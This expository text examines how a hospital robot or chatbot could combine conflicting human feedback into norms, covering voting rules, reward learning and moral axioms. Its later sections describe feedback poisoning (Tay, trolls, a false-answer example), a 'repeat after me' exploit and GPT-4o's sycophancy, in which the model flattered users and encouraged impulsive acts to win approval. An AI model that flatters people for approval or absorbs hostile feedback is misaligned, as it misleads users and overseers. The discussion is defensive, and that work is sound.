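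Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options has some defect of this kind. Suppose a rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are. It must put A above B if everyone does, and its ordering of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. The points rule breaks the last condition, since L affects the choice between Q and K.

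One-to-one contests between options can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters ranking three options: 4 choose the order A, B, C; 4 choose A, C, B; 9 choose B, C, A; 4 choose C, A, B; and 2 choose C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The points rule picks C, eliminating the option with the fewest first choices picks A, and ignoring the narrowest majority picks B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows, if their preferences can take any form. They may be rarer on a ward, where most preferences probably reflect a few shared concerns such as sleep and privacy.

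Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If trainers give scores and the robot averages them, a minority that cares a great deal can outweigh a majority that cares little. But averaging rewards exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who would honestly score a response 3, 6 and 6, an average of 5. If the first person gives 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that person wants. The median, or middle score, stays at 6, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But the median can ignore a minority completely. If the sixty trainers all give Q a 9, its median is 9 whatever scores the forty give.

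### Preference learning as a points rule

Many systems use an aggregation rule that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots, people compare two responses at a time. A program then fits a reward r to each response so that the following formula predicts their choices as well as possible:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared set of rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people want different things, the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as the points rule. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, so an option with a higher win rate gets a higher reward.

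| Option | Preferred to Q by | Preferred to K by | Preferred to L by | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Q | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| L | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The average win rates are the points from the earlier table divided by 200. With these rewards, the formula predicts that 58% of trainers prefer knocking to entering quietly, but only 40% do. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from fitting one set of rewards to two groups.

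The result assumes that trainers compare every pair equally often and that the program can give each option any reward. Changing the training procedure can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the answers on each pair to a majority verdict. The fitted rewards then rank options by how many one-to-one contests they win, so the robot would enter quietly. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how to obtain other voting rules by changing the loss function, which measures how badly the rewards fit the answers. The choice of training procedure could therefore determine whether the robot knocks, even though the nurses never hear about that choice.

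A real program usually calculates rewards from features of the situation, as with the coloured cells in the simulated hospital grid. This lets it evaluate new cases, but it also means the rewards can't be set independently of each other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a program of this kind can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first, which ordinary voting rules never do.

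Whether the points rule helps a minority depends on the options. It helps the forty in the hospital example, but with only two options it is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80 students each 1 unit worse off and 20 students each 20 units better off. Mentioning it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 units, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

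Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone. They propose predicting a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that the judgement depends on something missing from the data, such as who was answering.

They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model that predicted ranges and scored each response by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A hospital robot could refer cases with wide ranges to people. Choosing by the low end is a value judgement, since it favours whoever objects most.

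### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit such methods can lose. In its model, each option has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and β sets how consistently people choose the option they prefer. If β is 5, someone whose utility is 1 higher for the better option picks it 99.3% of the time, while someone whose utility is only 0.1 higher picks it 62% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

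If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so any method would deliver at most about 40% of the achievable average for some populations. When β is large, the standard method's distortion is at least about twice the minimum. If training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does with chatbots, the standard method's distortion may grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs for comparison.

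An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum even with that restriction. It looks for a policy that would get at least half the votes, on average, against any rival policy. The policy always chooses an option that beats all others if there is one, and chooses at random among the options, with set probabilities, if the majorities form a cycle. For the 23 voters, it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, whereas the points rule picks C.

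These are worst cases, and a typical ward may lose much less. A low distortion also doesn't protect a minority. In the hospital example, entering quietly beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would always choose it and the forty would get their last choice. Mixing also suits a chatbot better than a robot at a bedside, because patients need to know whether someone might walk in unannounced.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies which participants and groups bear the loss instead of reporting only a total. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can dilute a large group's strong preferences and erase rare but important ones.

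Asking each trainer more than one question can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. With a single comparison per person, a ward where nobody cares whether the robot knocks looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people and how common each type is. The robot must therefore record which answers came from the same trainer.

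### A learned vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, chose to aggregate people's views openly. They used 18.3 million answers that 1.3 million people had given on the Moral Machine website about which victims a self-driving car should spare. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn how much weight each voter gives to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally.
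3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest score.

The third step makes the system fast enough for an emergency. It also scores each outcome only on its own features, so removing an option never reverses the order of the others. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for their summary model, the outcome with the highest score wins under the points rule, one-to-one contests and most other common voting rules.

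Averaging the trainers' models already determines how their disagreements are resolved, so this method doesn't avoid the choice between voting rules. The summary model describes a single average voter who makes random errors, so it contains no opposing groups for the rules to treat differently. If sixty trainers give privacy a weight of 0 and forty give it 5, the average voter gives it 2, which no trainer did. Trainers who answer consistently also tend to get larger weights than those who answer erratically, so they have more influence on the average.

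The researchers compared the system's choices with the results of applying the points rule to a large sample of votes simulated from the individual voter models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with polling the models, but this comparison doesn't test how well the models represent the voters, who had each answered only about 14 questions. In a separate simulation with ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100.

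A later project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, is closer to what a hospital could do. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted on which organisations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their judgements predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Noothigattu and colleagues intended the vote as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. But when The Outline asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers, whom the system would kill, for its article *What would the average human do?*, the answers included a homeless person rather than someone with a home. The German commission's guidelines would not allow such a system, because they rule out decisions based on age, gender or disability.

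### Learning several reward functions

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep conflicting values separate for longer. The name stands for "Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning", and the method has two stages. The program first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. It also rescales the rewards so that a demonstrator with larger numbers does not dominate. It then combines them:

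total reward = w₁ × reward₁ + w₂ × reward₂ + ...

To find the weights, the program shows a person two examples of its behaviour and asks which is better. It updates its estimate of the weights after each answer and picks questions that should rule out the most remaining possibilities. If one nurse demonstrates protecting sleep and another protecting privacy, the robot could learn what each values and then ask a supervisor about cases where those values conflict.

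In one test of MORAL, a simulated robot in a small grid had to fight a fire and escort six lost people to safety. The designers supplied a reward for fighting the fire, and MORAL learned from 50 demonstrations to help people. After 25 questions to a simulated expert who put saving people first, the robot saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps fighting the fire. A program that learned a single reward function from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because the other program had neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward.

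A larger test used demonstrations that disagreed. The robot had to deliver packages, and one set of demonstrations showed it helping people while another showed it cleaning. In both sets, it avoided breaking vases. The researchers tried different target balances between delivering, helping and cleaning, and with 25 questions for each, the robot came close to most of them.

In a variant without the delivery reward, the simulated expert always preferred whichever behaviour broke more vases. The robot still learned to break fewer, because no weighting of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them. A robot can therefore follow a norm that all the demonstrators share even when the weights are badly chosen, if every demonstrator behaved safely and the program learned the norm correctly.

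Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers. Human answers would be less consistent, and when Peschl and colleagues made a tenth of the answers random, the robot matched the desired balance noticeably less well. Weighted sums can also exclude a compromise. Suppose entering quietly scores 10 for sleep and 0 for privacy, leaving the medicine outside scores 0 for sleep and 10 for privacy, and knocking scores 4 for each. Whatever positive weights the supervisor's answers imply, one of the other two options will score higher than knocking.

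A harder problem is that MORAL makes the conflict visible, but one person then settles it by answering the questions about trade-offs. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to share that decision. Its method learns a reward model for each person, as an individual mix of a few shared components, and then applies an explicit voting rule. A hospital could let its trainers vote on the weights, though it would still have to choose the voting rule.

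### Separate norms for each community or user

Sometimes the robot can follow each person's preference separately instead of making one decision for everyone. If Ms. Jones wants it to knock and Mr. Lee wants to sleep, it can knock at her door and enter his quietly. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) presents a system that stores which options each user likes, dislikes or doesn't mind. The system checks whether their preferences conflict and, if they do, weighs the arguments for and against each option.

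Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, store each norm as the belief of a particular person or institution. When a person changes their mind, their later statement prevails over their earlier one. If your sister once told you not to help her cook and now says "Help me cook these vegetables", the new request applies. This rule doesn't settle conflicts between people. If Ms. Jones asks you to knock and her room-mate then asks for silence, the second request does not take priority just because it came later.

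Norms can also belong to an institution. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) presents a framework in which a robot takes on a role in an institution, with that role's obligations, and works out what abstract norms mean in its actual surroundings. The same robot could then follow different norms in a hospital and a school. For the home, Kim and colleagues' LUDIUS benchmark similarly separates personal preferences from household rules, which apply to everyone who meets the stated conditions. It also tests conflicts between two people's requests, as when one person has asked the robot for scissors and another picks up the only pair.

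Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems for different groups to splitting up for dinner instead of forcing a minority into a restaurant it dislikes. Developers could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or after seeing who agrees with whom. But splitting can divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals may conflict. On a ward, separate norms work for single rooms but not for shared rooms and corridors, where one person's preference affects everyone else.

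### Whose norms count

Before choosing trainers, a hospital has to decide what their answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, in which people extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide on behalf of a population. To extend their own judgement, designers should pick people who would answer as they would, and can test them against model answers. For evidence, they should pick people who are likely to know. For authority, they need a representative sample, and testing its members against model answers would defeat the purpose. Reliability weights are therefore reasonable when the question is whether Ms. Jones can hear a soft voice. If the question is whether her privacy matters more than her sleep, weighting people by how often they agree with the majority gives the minority less say.

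Malle holds that the norms that count are those of the community in which the robot works. Its members live with the robot's behaviour, know the setting and already hold one another to its norms. They can also know things that outsiders cannot. Li and colleagues point out that a newcomer who fails to learn local norms can burden others and disrupt the group. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* suggests participatory design, in which particular communities help establish which norms a robot should follow.

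One objection is that a ward is not a single community. Nurses stay for years and give most of the feedback, while patients, who have the most at stake when someone enters their room, leave after a few days. Malle's definition partly answers this, because a norm requires enough members of a community to follow it and demand that others do too. If trainers split 60 to 40, the robot may have found two groups with different norms and should record both. It still has to act at the door, though, and the definition provides no way to choose between the two norms.

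Edmond Awad, who had helped to build the learned vote, and Sydney Levine later argued in Behavioral Scientist that public judgement should only advise policymakers. Experts have time to study the facts, but they may not know what the public wants, and public comment periods mostly attract people with a strong interest. Experts can also contradict themselves. Germany's commission on self-driving cars recommended programming the cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Public opinion could settle such a conflict. When policymakers overrule the public, knowing its views helps them prepare an explanation.

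Officials can ignore advice, but people can then question them and demand reasons, which they cannot do with an average of 1.3 million sets of weights. A hospital's ethics committee could play the same role, informed by surveys of patients and staff. This suits rules that the hospital can settle in advance, but is less useful for the many small conflicts a robot faces in a day.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that any system trained on several people's feedback already aggregates their values, so its designers should deliberately choose both the aggregation rule and the people who give feedback. Ideally, everyone affected should have a say. Where that is impractical, a hospital could draw a representative sample, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or let patients and staff elect representatives. A small jury could rank the options in each training case, and the robot would learn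 from the jury's combined ranking. Alternatively, a program could learn to predict how different groups would judge an action and weight each prediction by the group's share of the population, so that people who gave more feedback would not have more influence.

Every voting rule has defects, so choosing one is a value judgement, and people who disagree about knocking may disagree about the rule too. This is a reason to choose the rule openly, because the forty trainers can hardly object to the hospital's use of a majority vote if it is hidden in a loss function. They may also accept losing more readily if the same rule sometimes protects them on other questions.

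Some critics reject the idea that a vote can make a robot ethical. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that crowdsourcing makes an AI "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people" are. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers who measure a system against the Moral Machine's results are substituting survey data for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues called their system's decisions "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a credible decision is not necessarily ethical. It adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was already an ethical choice, so the researchers had relied on a moral judgement that did not come from the vote.

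Defenders reply that moral philosophers have disagreed for centuries, so a designer who refuses to ask the public must rely on someone else's contested opinion. Procaccia told The Outline that democracy has flaws but works overall. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the argument that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. But it doesn't remove mistakes that people share, as the system's answer about homeless people showed.

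The weight of the objection depends on the norm. Knocking twice is a convention, so if a ward has settled on it, that agreement is most of what makes it right. Agreement does much less to justify a moral norm. If sixty trainers wanted the robot to treat homeless patients roughly, the size of the majority would be no reason to obey them, and designers may need moral axioms that override opinion. The disagreement over Q and K involves both kinds of norm. How to knock is a convention, but whether a patient may refuse to have anyone enter while she sleeps concerns her rights. The hospital could let Ms. Jones decide that for her own room, and use the trainers' vote only for patients who haven't said what they want.

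## Hostile feedback, popular feedback and limits on what trainers can change

Voting rules can help a hospital settle honest disagreements between trainers. They offer less protection when some trainers want the robot to misbehave, or when most trainers reward whatever pleases them at the time. Both problems have occurred in public chatbots, the first in Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and the second in OpenAI's ChatGPT after an update in 2025.

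### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan soon urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay began posting such language itself, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day.

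Many of the worst posts by Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, required no learning, although people often say that Twitter users taught it to be racist. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports, from a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, that many of the nastiest were users' own words, which Tay copied when told to "repeat after me". Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it is not publicly known whether Microsoft had built in this ability.

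Other offensive posts were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now".

The AI Incident Database account treats the Gervais reply as something Tay learned from its attackers. So does a case study by MITRE, a US research organisation, reproduced in PromptRiskDB. The case study classes the attack as a corruption of Tay's training data. Both accounts may be right, but the reply alone doesn't prove it. Microsoft had built Tay from public data before the release, and a program that combines phrases without understanding them could have produced the sentence from that data.

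Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. It first said some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how some people were interacting with it. A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and admitted a critical oversight. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during a test, and Tay posted about drugs.

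A robot that repeats an insult on command needs a different fix from one that has learned to insult people. If a visitor can make a hospital robot shout an insult by telling it to repeat one, its designers should remove or restrict the repeat command. If the robot later insults a patient unprompted, the designers have to find out which feedback it learned from and undo the effect.

### How approval made ChatGPT flatter people

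On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Although nobody had attacked the model, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

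An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the users' ratings are the same and none of them is false.

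Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

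OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But offering several personalities would not remove the problem, because people can approve of answers that are bad for them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat in which a user praised a model for answers that got around its safeguards. A model trained on such praise would become more likely to give harmful answers.

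### From chatbots to a hospital robot

Some lessons from Tay and GPT-4o apply to robots, even though both systems produced text and neither learned norms by the methods researchers have proposed for robots. A robot that treats every answer as honest can learn from people who want to corrupt it, and a robot that maximises approval can learn to please its trainers at someone else's expense.

For example, suppose visitors who are worried about Ms. Jones ask the nurse assistant what is wrong with her, and they thank it when it tells them. Ms. Jones would object, but she is asleep and never learns of the conversation. The feedback is sincere and unanimous, but it rewards the robot for breaking a confidence. Giving accurate trainers more weight would not help, because the visitors are accurately reporting what they like.

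A hospital robot has fewer trainers than ChatGPT has users, and they are less anonymous. Hospital staff wear badges, and a nurse who repeatedly gave a robot false feedback would risk her job. But because a ward has few trainers, each has more influence than an ordinary ChatGPT user. A large crowd doesn't guarantee safety either. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could change a shared language model's answers to everyone.

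A robot's mistakes can also be harder to reverse. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets, although people had already read and copied them. If a robot learns to lower the bed rail whenever someone shouts at it, and a patient falls out of bed as a result, restoring the robot's earlier software will not undo the fall.

### Twenty false answers

How quickly hostile feedback can change a norm depends on how the robot combines the answers it receives. The simplified weighted update sets each new bound to 0.9 × old bound + 0.1 × answer, where a "no" counts as 0.

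Suppose the robot holds the norm "do not read charts aloud to visitors" with an interval of [0.9, 1], and someone falsely tells it twenty times that there is no such norm. Each denial multiplies both bounds by 0.9, so twenty denials lower the interval to about [0.11, 0.12].

For comparison, suppose a second robot takes a plain average of all the answers it has received. It starts with 200 answers, of which 180 are yes.

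| False noes | Weighted update | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.90, 1.00] | 0.90 |
| 1 | [0.81, 0.90] | 0.90 |
| 7 | [0.43, 0.48] | 0.87 |
| 10 | [0.31, 0.35] | 0.86 |
| 20 | [0.11, 0.12] | 0.82 |

With the weighted update, seven false answers are enough to push the whole interval below one half. After twenty, its width has also fallen from 0.1 to about 0.01. The robot would therefore appear almost certain that the norm does not exist, and a rule to ask people when the interval is wide would not apply.

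The plain average barely moves, but it is just as slow to follow a real change. Suppose the hospital decides that robots should no longer announce themselves at night, and the robot also has 180 yeses among 200 earlier answers about that norm. Even if everyone now answers no, the average falls below one half only after 161 new answers. At five answers a day, this would take more than a month, during which the robot would keep waking patients. With the weighted update, the robot would adapt on the second day.

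Choosing a weight between these extremes doesn't remove the conflict. If each new answer had a weight of 0.02, it would take 32 noes to bring the midpoint of the first robot's interval below one half, whether they were lies or honest reports of a new rule. The formula receives the same zeros in both cases, so a defence against lies has to use other information, such as who gave each answer, how it fits with that person's other feedback and whether anyone has checked it.

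### Filtering out hostile trainers

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to remove hostile feedback automatically. They trained a small language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were "trolls" of various kinds. Crowd workers wrote the messages, but the researchers added the trolls' false labels themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong.

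The most successful filter for most kinds of troll worked as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and let it predict the labels.
3. Calculate how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and remove users who disagree too often.
4. For the remaining users, remove only the individual labels that disagree.
5. Train the final model on what is left.

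The third step relies on trolls' tendency to offend repeatedly. One odd label could be a mistake or an unusual case, but eight odd labels out of ten suggest a pattern. The fourth step keeps the useful labels from people who are only sometimes wrong.

The table gives the final model's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. With no trolls and no filter, it was 4%. The last column assumes a perfect filter, which removes all of the trolls' data and nothing else.

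| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only subtle abuse and labelled it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering by user and message greatly reduced the damage from trolls who reversed their labels. It caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false, so it also discarded a lot of good feedback. Losing so many honest corrections would be a problem on a ward where the robot gets only a few a day.

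Filters made the results worse against the last kind of troll, whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". Removing whole users without checking individual messages had the highest error rate, at 38%. The researchers suggest that a lack of correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse was part of the reason. A model trained on the trolls' labels would learn to classify such messages as safe, so it would tend to accept the trolls' labels and could flag helpers' correct labels as errors.

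A robot could face the same problem with its most serious norms. Nurses correct its announcements every day, so a visitor who lied about those would stand out, but nurses rarely see anyone ask it to reveal a diagnosis. If only visitors who wanted the diagnosis gave feedback on such requests, their answers would agree and the filter would not flag them. Staff should therefore supply correct answers about rare but serious cases before anyone else does.

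Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowd workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a filter that considered each user's other messages detected bad ones better than a filter that judged each message alone. This supports looking at a person's record. However, the test concerned the quality of people's messages rather than the honesty of their feedback, so it does not show how many false corrections a filter would catch on a ward.

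Later work has looked for guarantees instead of average results. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify how well a learning program withstands an attacker who adapts as the program learns. It applies the method to tasks that include training a simple reward model on people's ratings of chatbot answers. Such a certificate would be useful to a hospital, which can't test its robot against every possible attack, but it holds only if the proof's assumptions about the attacker and the program are met.

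### Caps, delayed updates and rollback

A cap limits how much one person can change, whether or not a filter flags them. Suppose the robot counts each person only once a week for each norm. If one visitor gave all twenty false "no" answers, the interval for reading charts would fall only to [0.81, 0.9]. If four people gave them, it would fall to about [0.59, 0.66]. It would take seven people, rather than seven answers from one person, to push the whole interval below one half.

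The cap should apply to each norm separately. Otherwise a nurse who noticed five different mistakes on one shift could correct only one of them. The cap also requires the robot to identify who is speaking. This is feasible for staff with badges, harder for visitors, and harder still online, where one person can open many accounts. Even with a cap, a large group could mislead the robot by agreeing to give the same false answer.

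Delaying updates gives people time to examine the feedback, and the chatbot BlenderBot 3 was an early example of this approach. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes plans to publish updated versions of the chatbot and warns that learning from the public requires methods that withstand hostile behaviour. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), the developers analysed a fixed set of conversations and ratings, collected between 5 August and 17 November 2022, before training on it.

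On a ward, a reviewer could check the week's corrections before they changed the robot's norms. Twenty objections about charts, all from one bedside on one evening, would be easy to spot. But the robot would also keep making any real mistake until the review. As a compromise, a correction could take effect at once for the person and room concerned, but wait for review before applying elsewhere. The hospital should review requests to relax a serious prohibition before they take effect anywhere, since even one could do harm. Corrections that forbid something new also need review, because a hostile trainer could do damage by teaching the robot that it must not deliver medicine.

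The GPT-4o case shows that a review accomplishes little if good ratings can overrule it. OpenAI has since planned to let volunteers test some models earlier. It has also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when users' ratings are good and it can't measure the problem precisely. A hospital could similarly let a reviewer reject a change that most visitors like.

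Developers can undo a bad update by restoring an earlier version of the system. OpenAI completed its release on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. People used the flattering version for several days even though the company was monitoring it closely. A hospital with fewer staff to watch its robots might take longer to notice a problem.

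Rollback also removes anything good the system has learned since the saved version. A robot that stores each judgement with its source can avoid this. In the example with 200 earlier answers, deleting the twenty false ones raises the plain average from 0.82 back to 0.90 and keeps everyone else's answers. With the weighted update, the robot would have to start from a saved interval and reapply the honest answers in order. A neural network that has already learned from the false feedback is harder to repair, because its developers usually have to retrain it or return to an old copy.

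### Putting some norms beyond the trainers' reach

Caps, filters and reviews all work only if honest trainers outnumber hostile ones or somebody notices the attack. Another approach is to fix a few norms in advance so that feedback cannot change them. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested this on a program that otherwise used Dempster-Shafer theory to learn norms from testimony.

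They gave it five moral axioms. Four prohibited it from harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom or hindering their access to resources. The fifth required it to help others.

The program keeps what it infers from the axioms separate from what people have told it. When someone asks about an action, it first looks for a chain of facts that connects the action to an axiom, and it relies on testimony only if it finds none. Suppose people keep telling it that kicking a dog is good. Its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent (a being capable of acting) and that kicking an agent harms it. Harming agents is forbidden, so the program concludes that kicking a dog is too, regardless of the testimony.

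The test used 109 different cases of bad behaviour, 34 moral and 75 conventional, from psychological studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. A child hitting his brother is a typical moral case, and a boy entering the girls' bathroom is a typical conventional one. Olson and Forbus reversed all the labels to create what they call the "Inverted World", where people are supposed to hit each other, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. They trained one version of the program with the axioms and one without, then asked both what was permissible.

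The program should have rejected the reversed labels on moral cases but adopted those on conventions, because a convention is whatever the community has settled on.

| Type of case | Cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, based on an obligation | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional | 75 | 75 | 74 |

Without axioms, the program accepted everything it was told, including that killing and stealing were permissible. With them, it got 28 of the 34 moral cases right and still learned all but one of the conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it connected to harm. When Olson and Forbus trained the two versions on correct labels, both answered all 109 questions correctly, so the axioms mattered only when the testimony was bad.

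The program also gave reasons for its verdicts. In 26 of the 28 moral cases it got right, it cited the axiom the researchers had expected. In the other two, it cited a different but understandable one. For instance, it rejected coercing someone with a gun because this was harmful, whereas the researchers had classed it as a restriction of freedom.

The perfect result for prohibitions is encouraging, but it rests on only 27 cases. A program that failed one time in ten would still pass all of them about 6% of the time. The researchers also influenced the outcome somewhat. They added concepts that the program's knowledge base lacked, and where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. A robot on a ward would meet cases that nobody had prepared in this way.

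### Why prohibitions held and obligations did not

The program could defend prohibitions better than obligations because the two lead to different conclusions. It uses two rules:

- If doing x always involves doing y, and y is forbidden, then x is forbidden.
- If doing x always involves doing y, and x is obligatory, then y is obligatory.

The first rule derives specific prohibitions from a general one, so a single prohibition covers many actions that its author never thought of. For example, if revealing private information is forbidden, so is reading out Ms. Jones' chart to a visitor, because doing so always reveals private information.

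Under the second rule, inference runs the other way, from specific acts to general ones. If the robot must bring Ms. Jones water, then it must help her, but a duty to help her doesn't imply a duty to bring her water, since it could help in other ways. The general axiom "help others" therefore does not tell the program which specific acts are obligatory. When the program was taught in the Inverted World that people should not share or help the injured, it usually could not make an inference that would let it reject this.

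Olson and Forbus connect the difference to Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what one must or must not do, and imperfect duties, which require judgement about when and how to act. They suggest making obligations more specific, such as "donate once a year" instead of "help others", and having the program consider what happens if it doesn't act. If failing to share would restrict someone's freedom, a prohibition could protect the obligation to share.

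This gap is serious for the nurse assistant. Even if hostile trainers can't teach it to hit a patient, they might teach it to ignore a patient who calls for help. The hospital could replace "help patients" with specific duties, such as fetching a nurse whenever a patient falls or presses the call button. But the hospital would then have to foresee those duties, which learning from people was supposed to make unnecessary.

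An attacker could also lie to the robot about the facts instead of trying to change its axioms. A visitor who can't persuade the robot that revealing private information is acceptable might tell it that Ms. Jones has consented. Tan and colleagues' robot had a similar weakness, since it obeyed a user who falsely claimed to own an object. The robot therefore needs stronger evidence than a stranger's word, such as a signed form in the hospital's records, before it accepts a fact that would permit an otherwise forbidden action.

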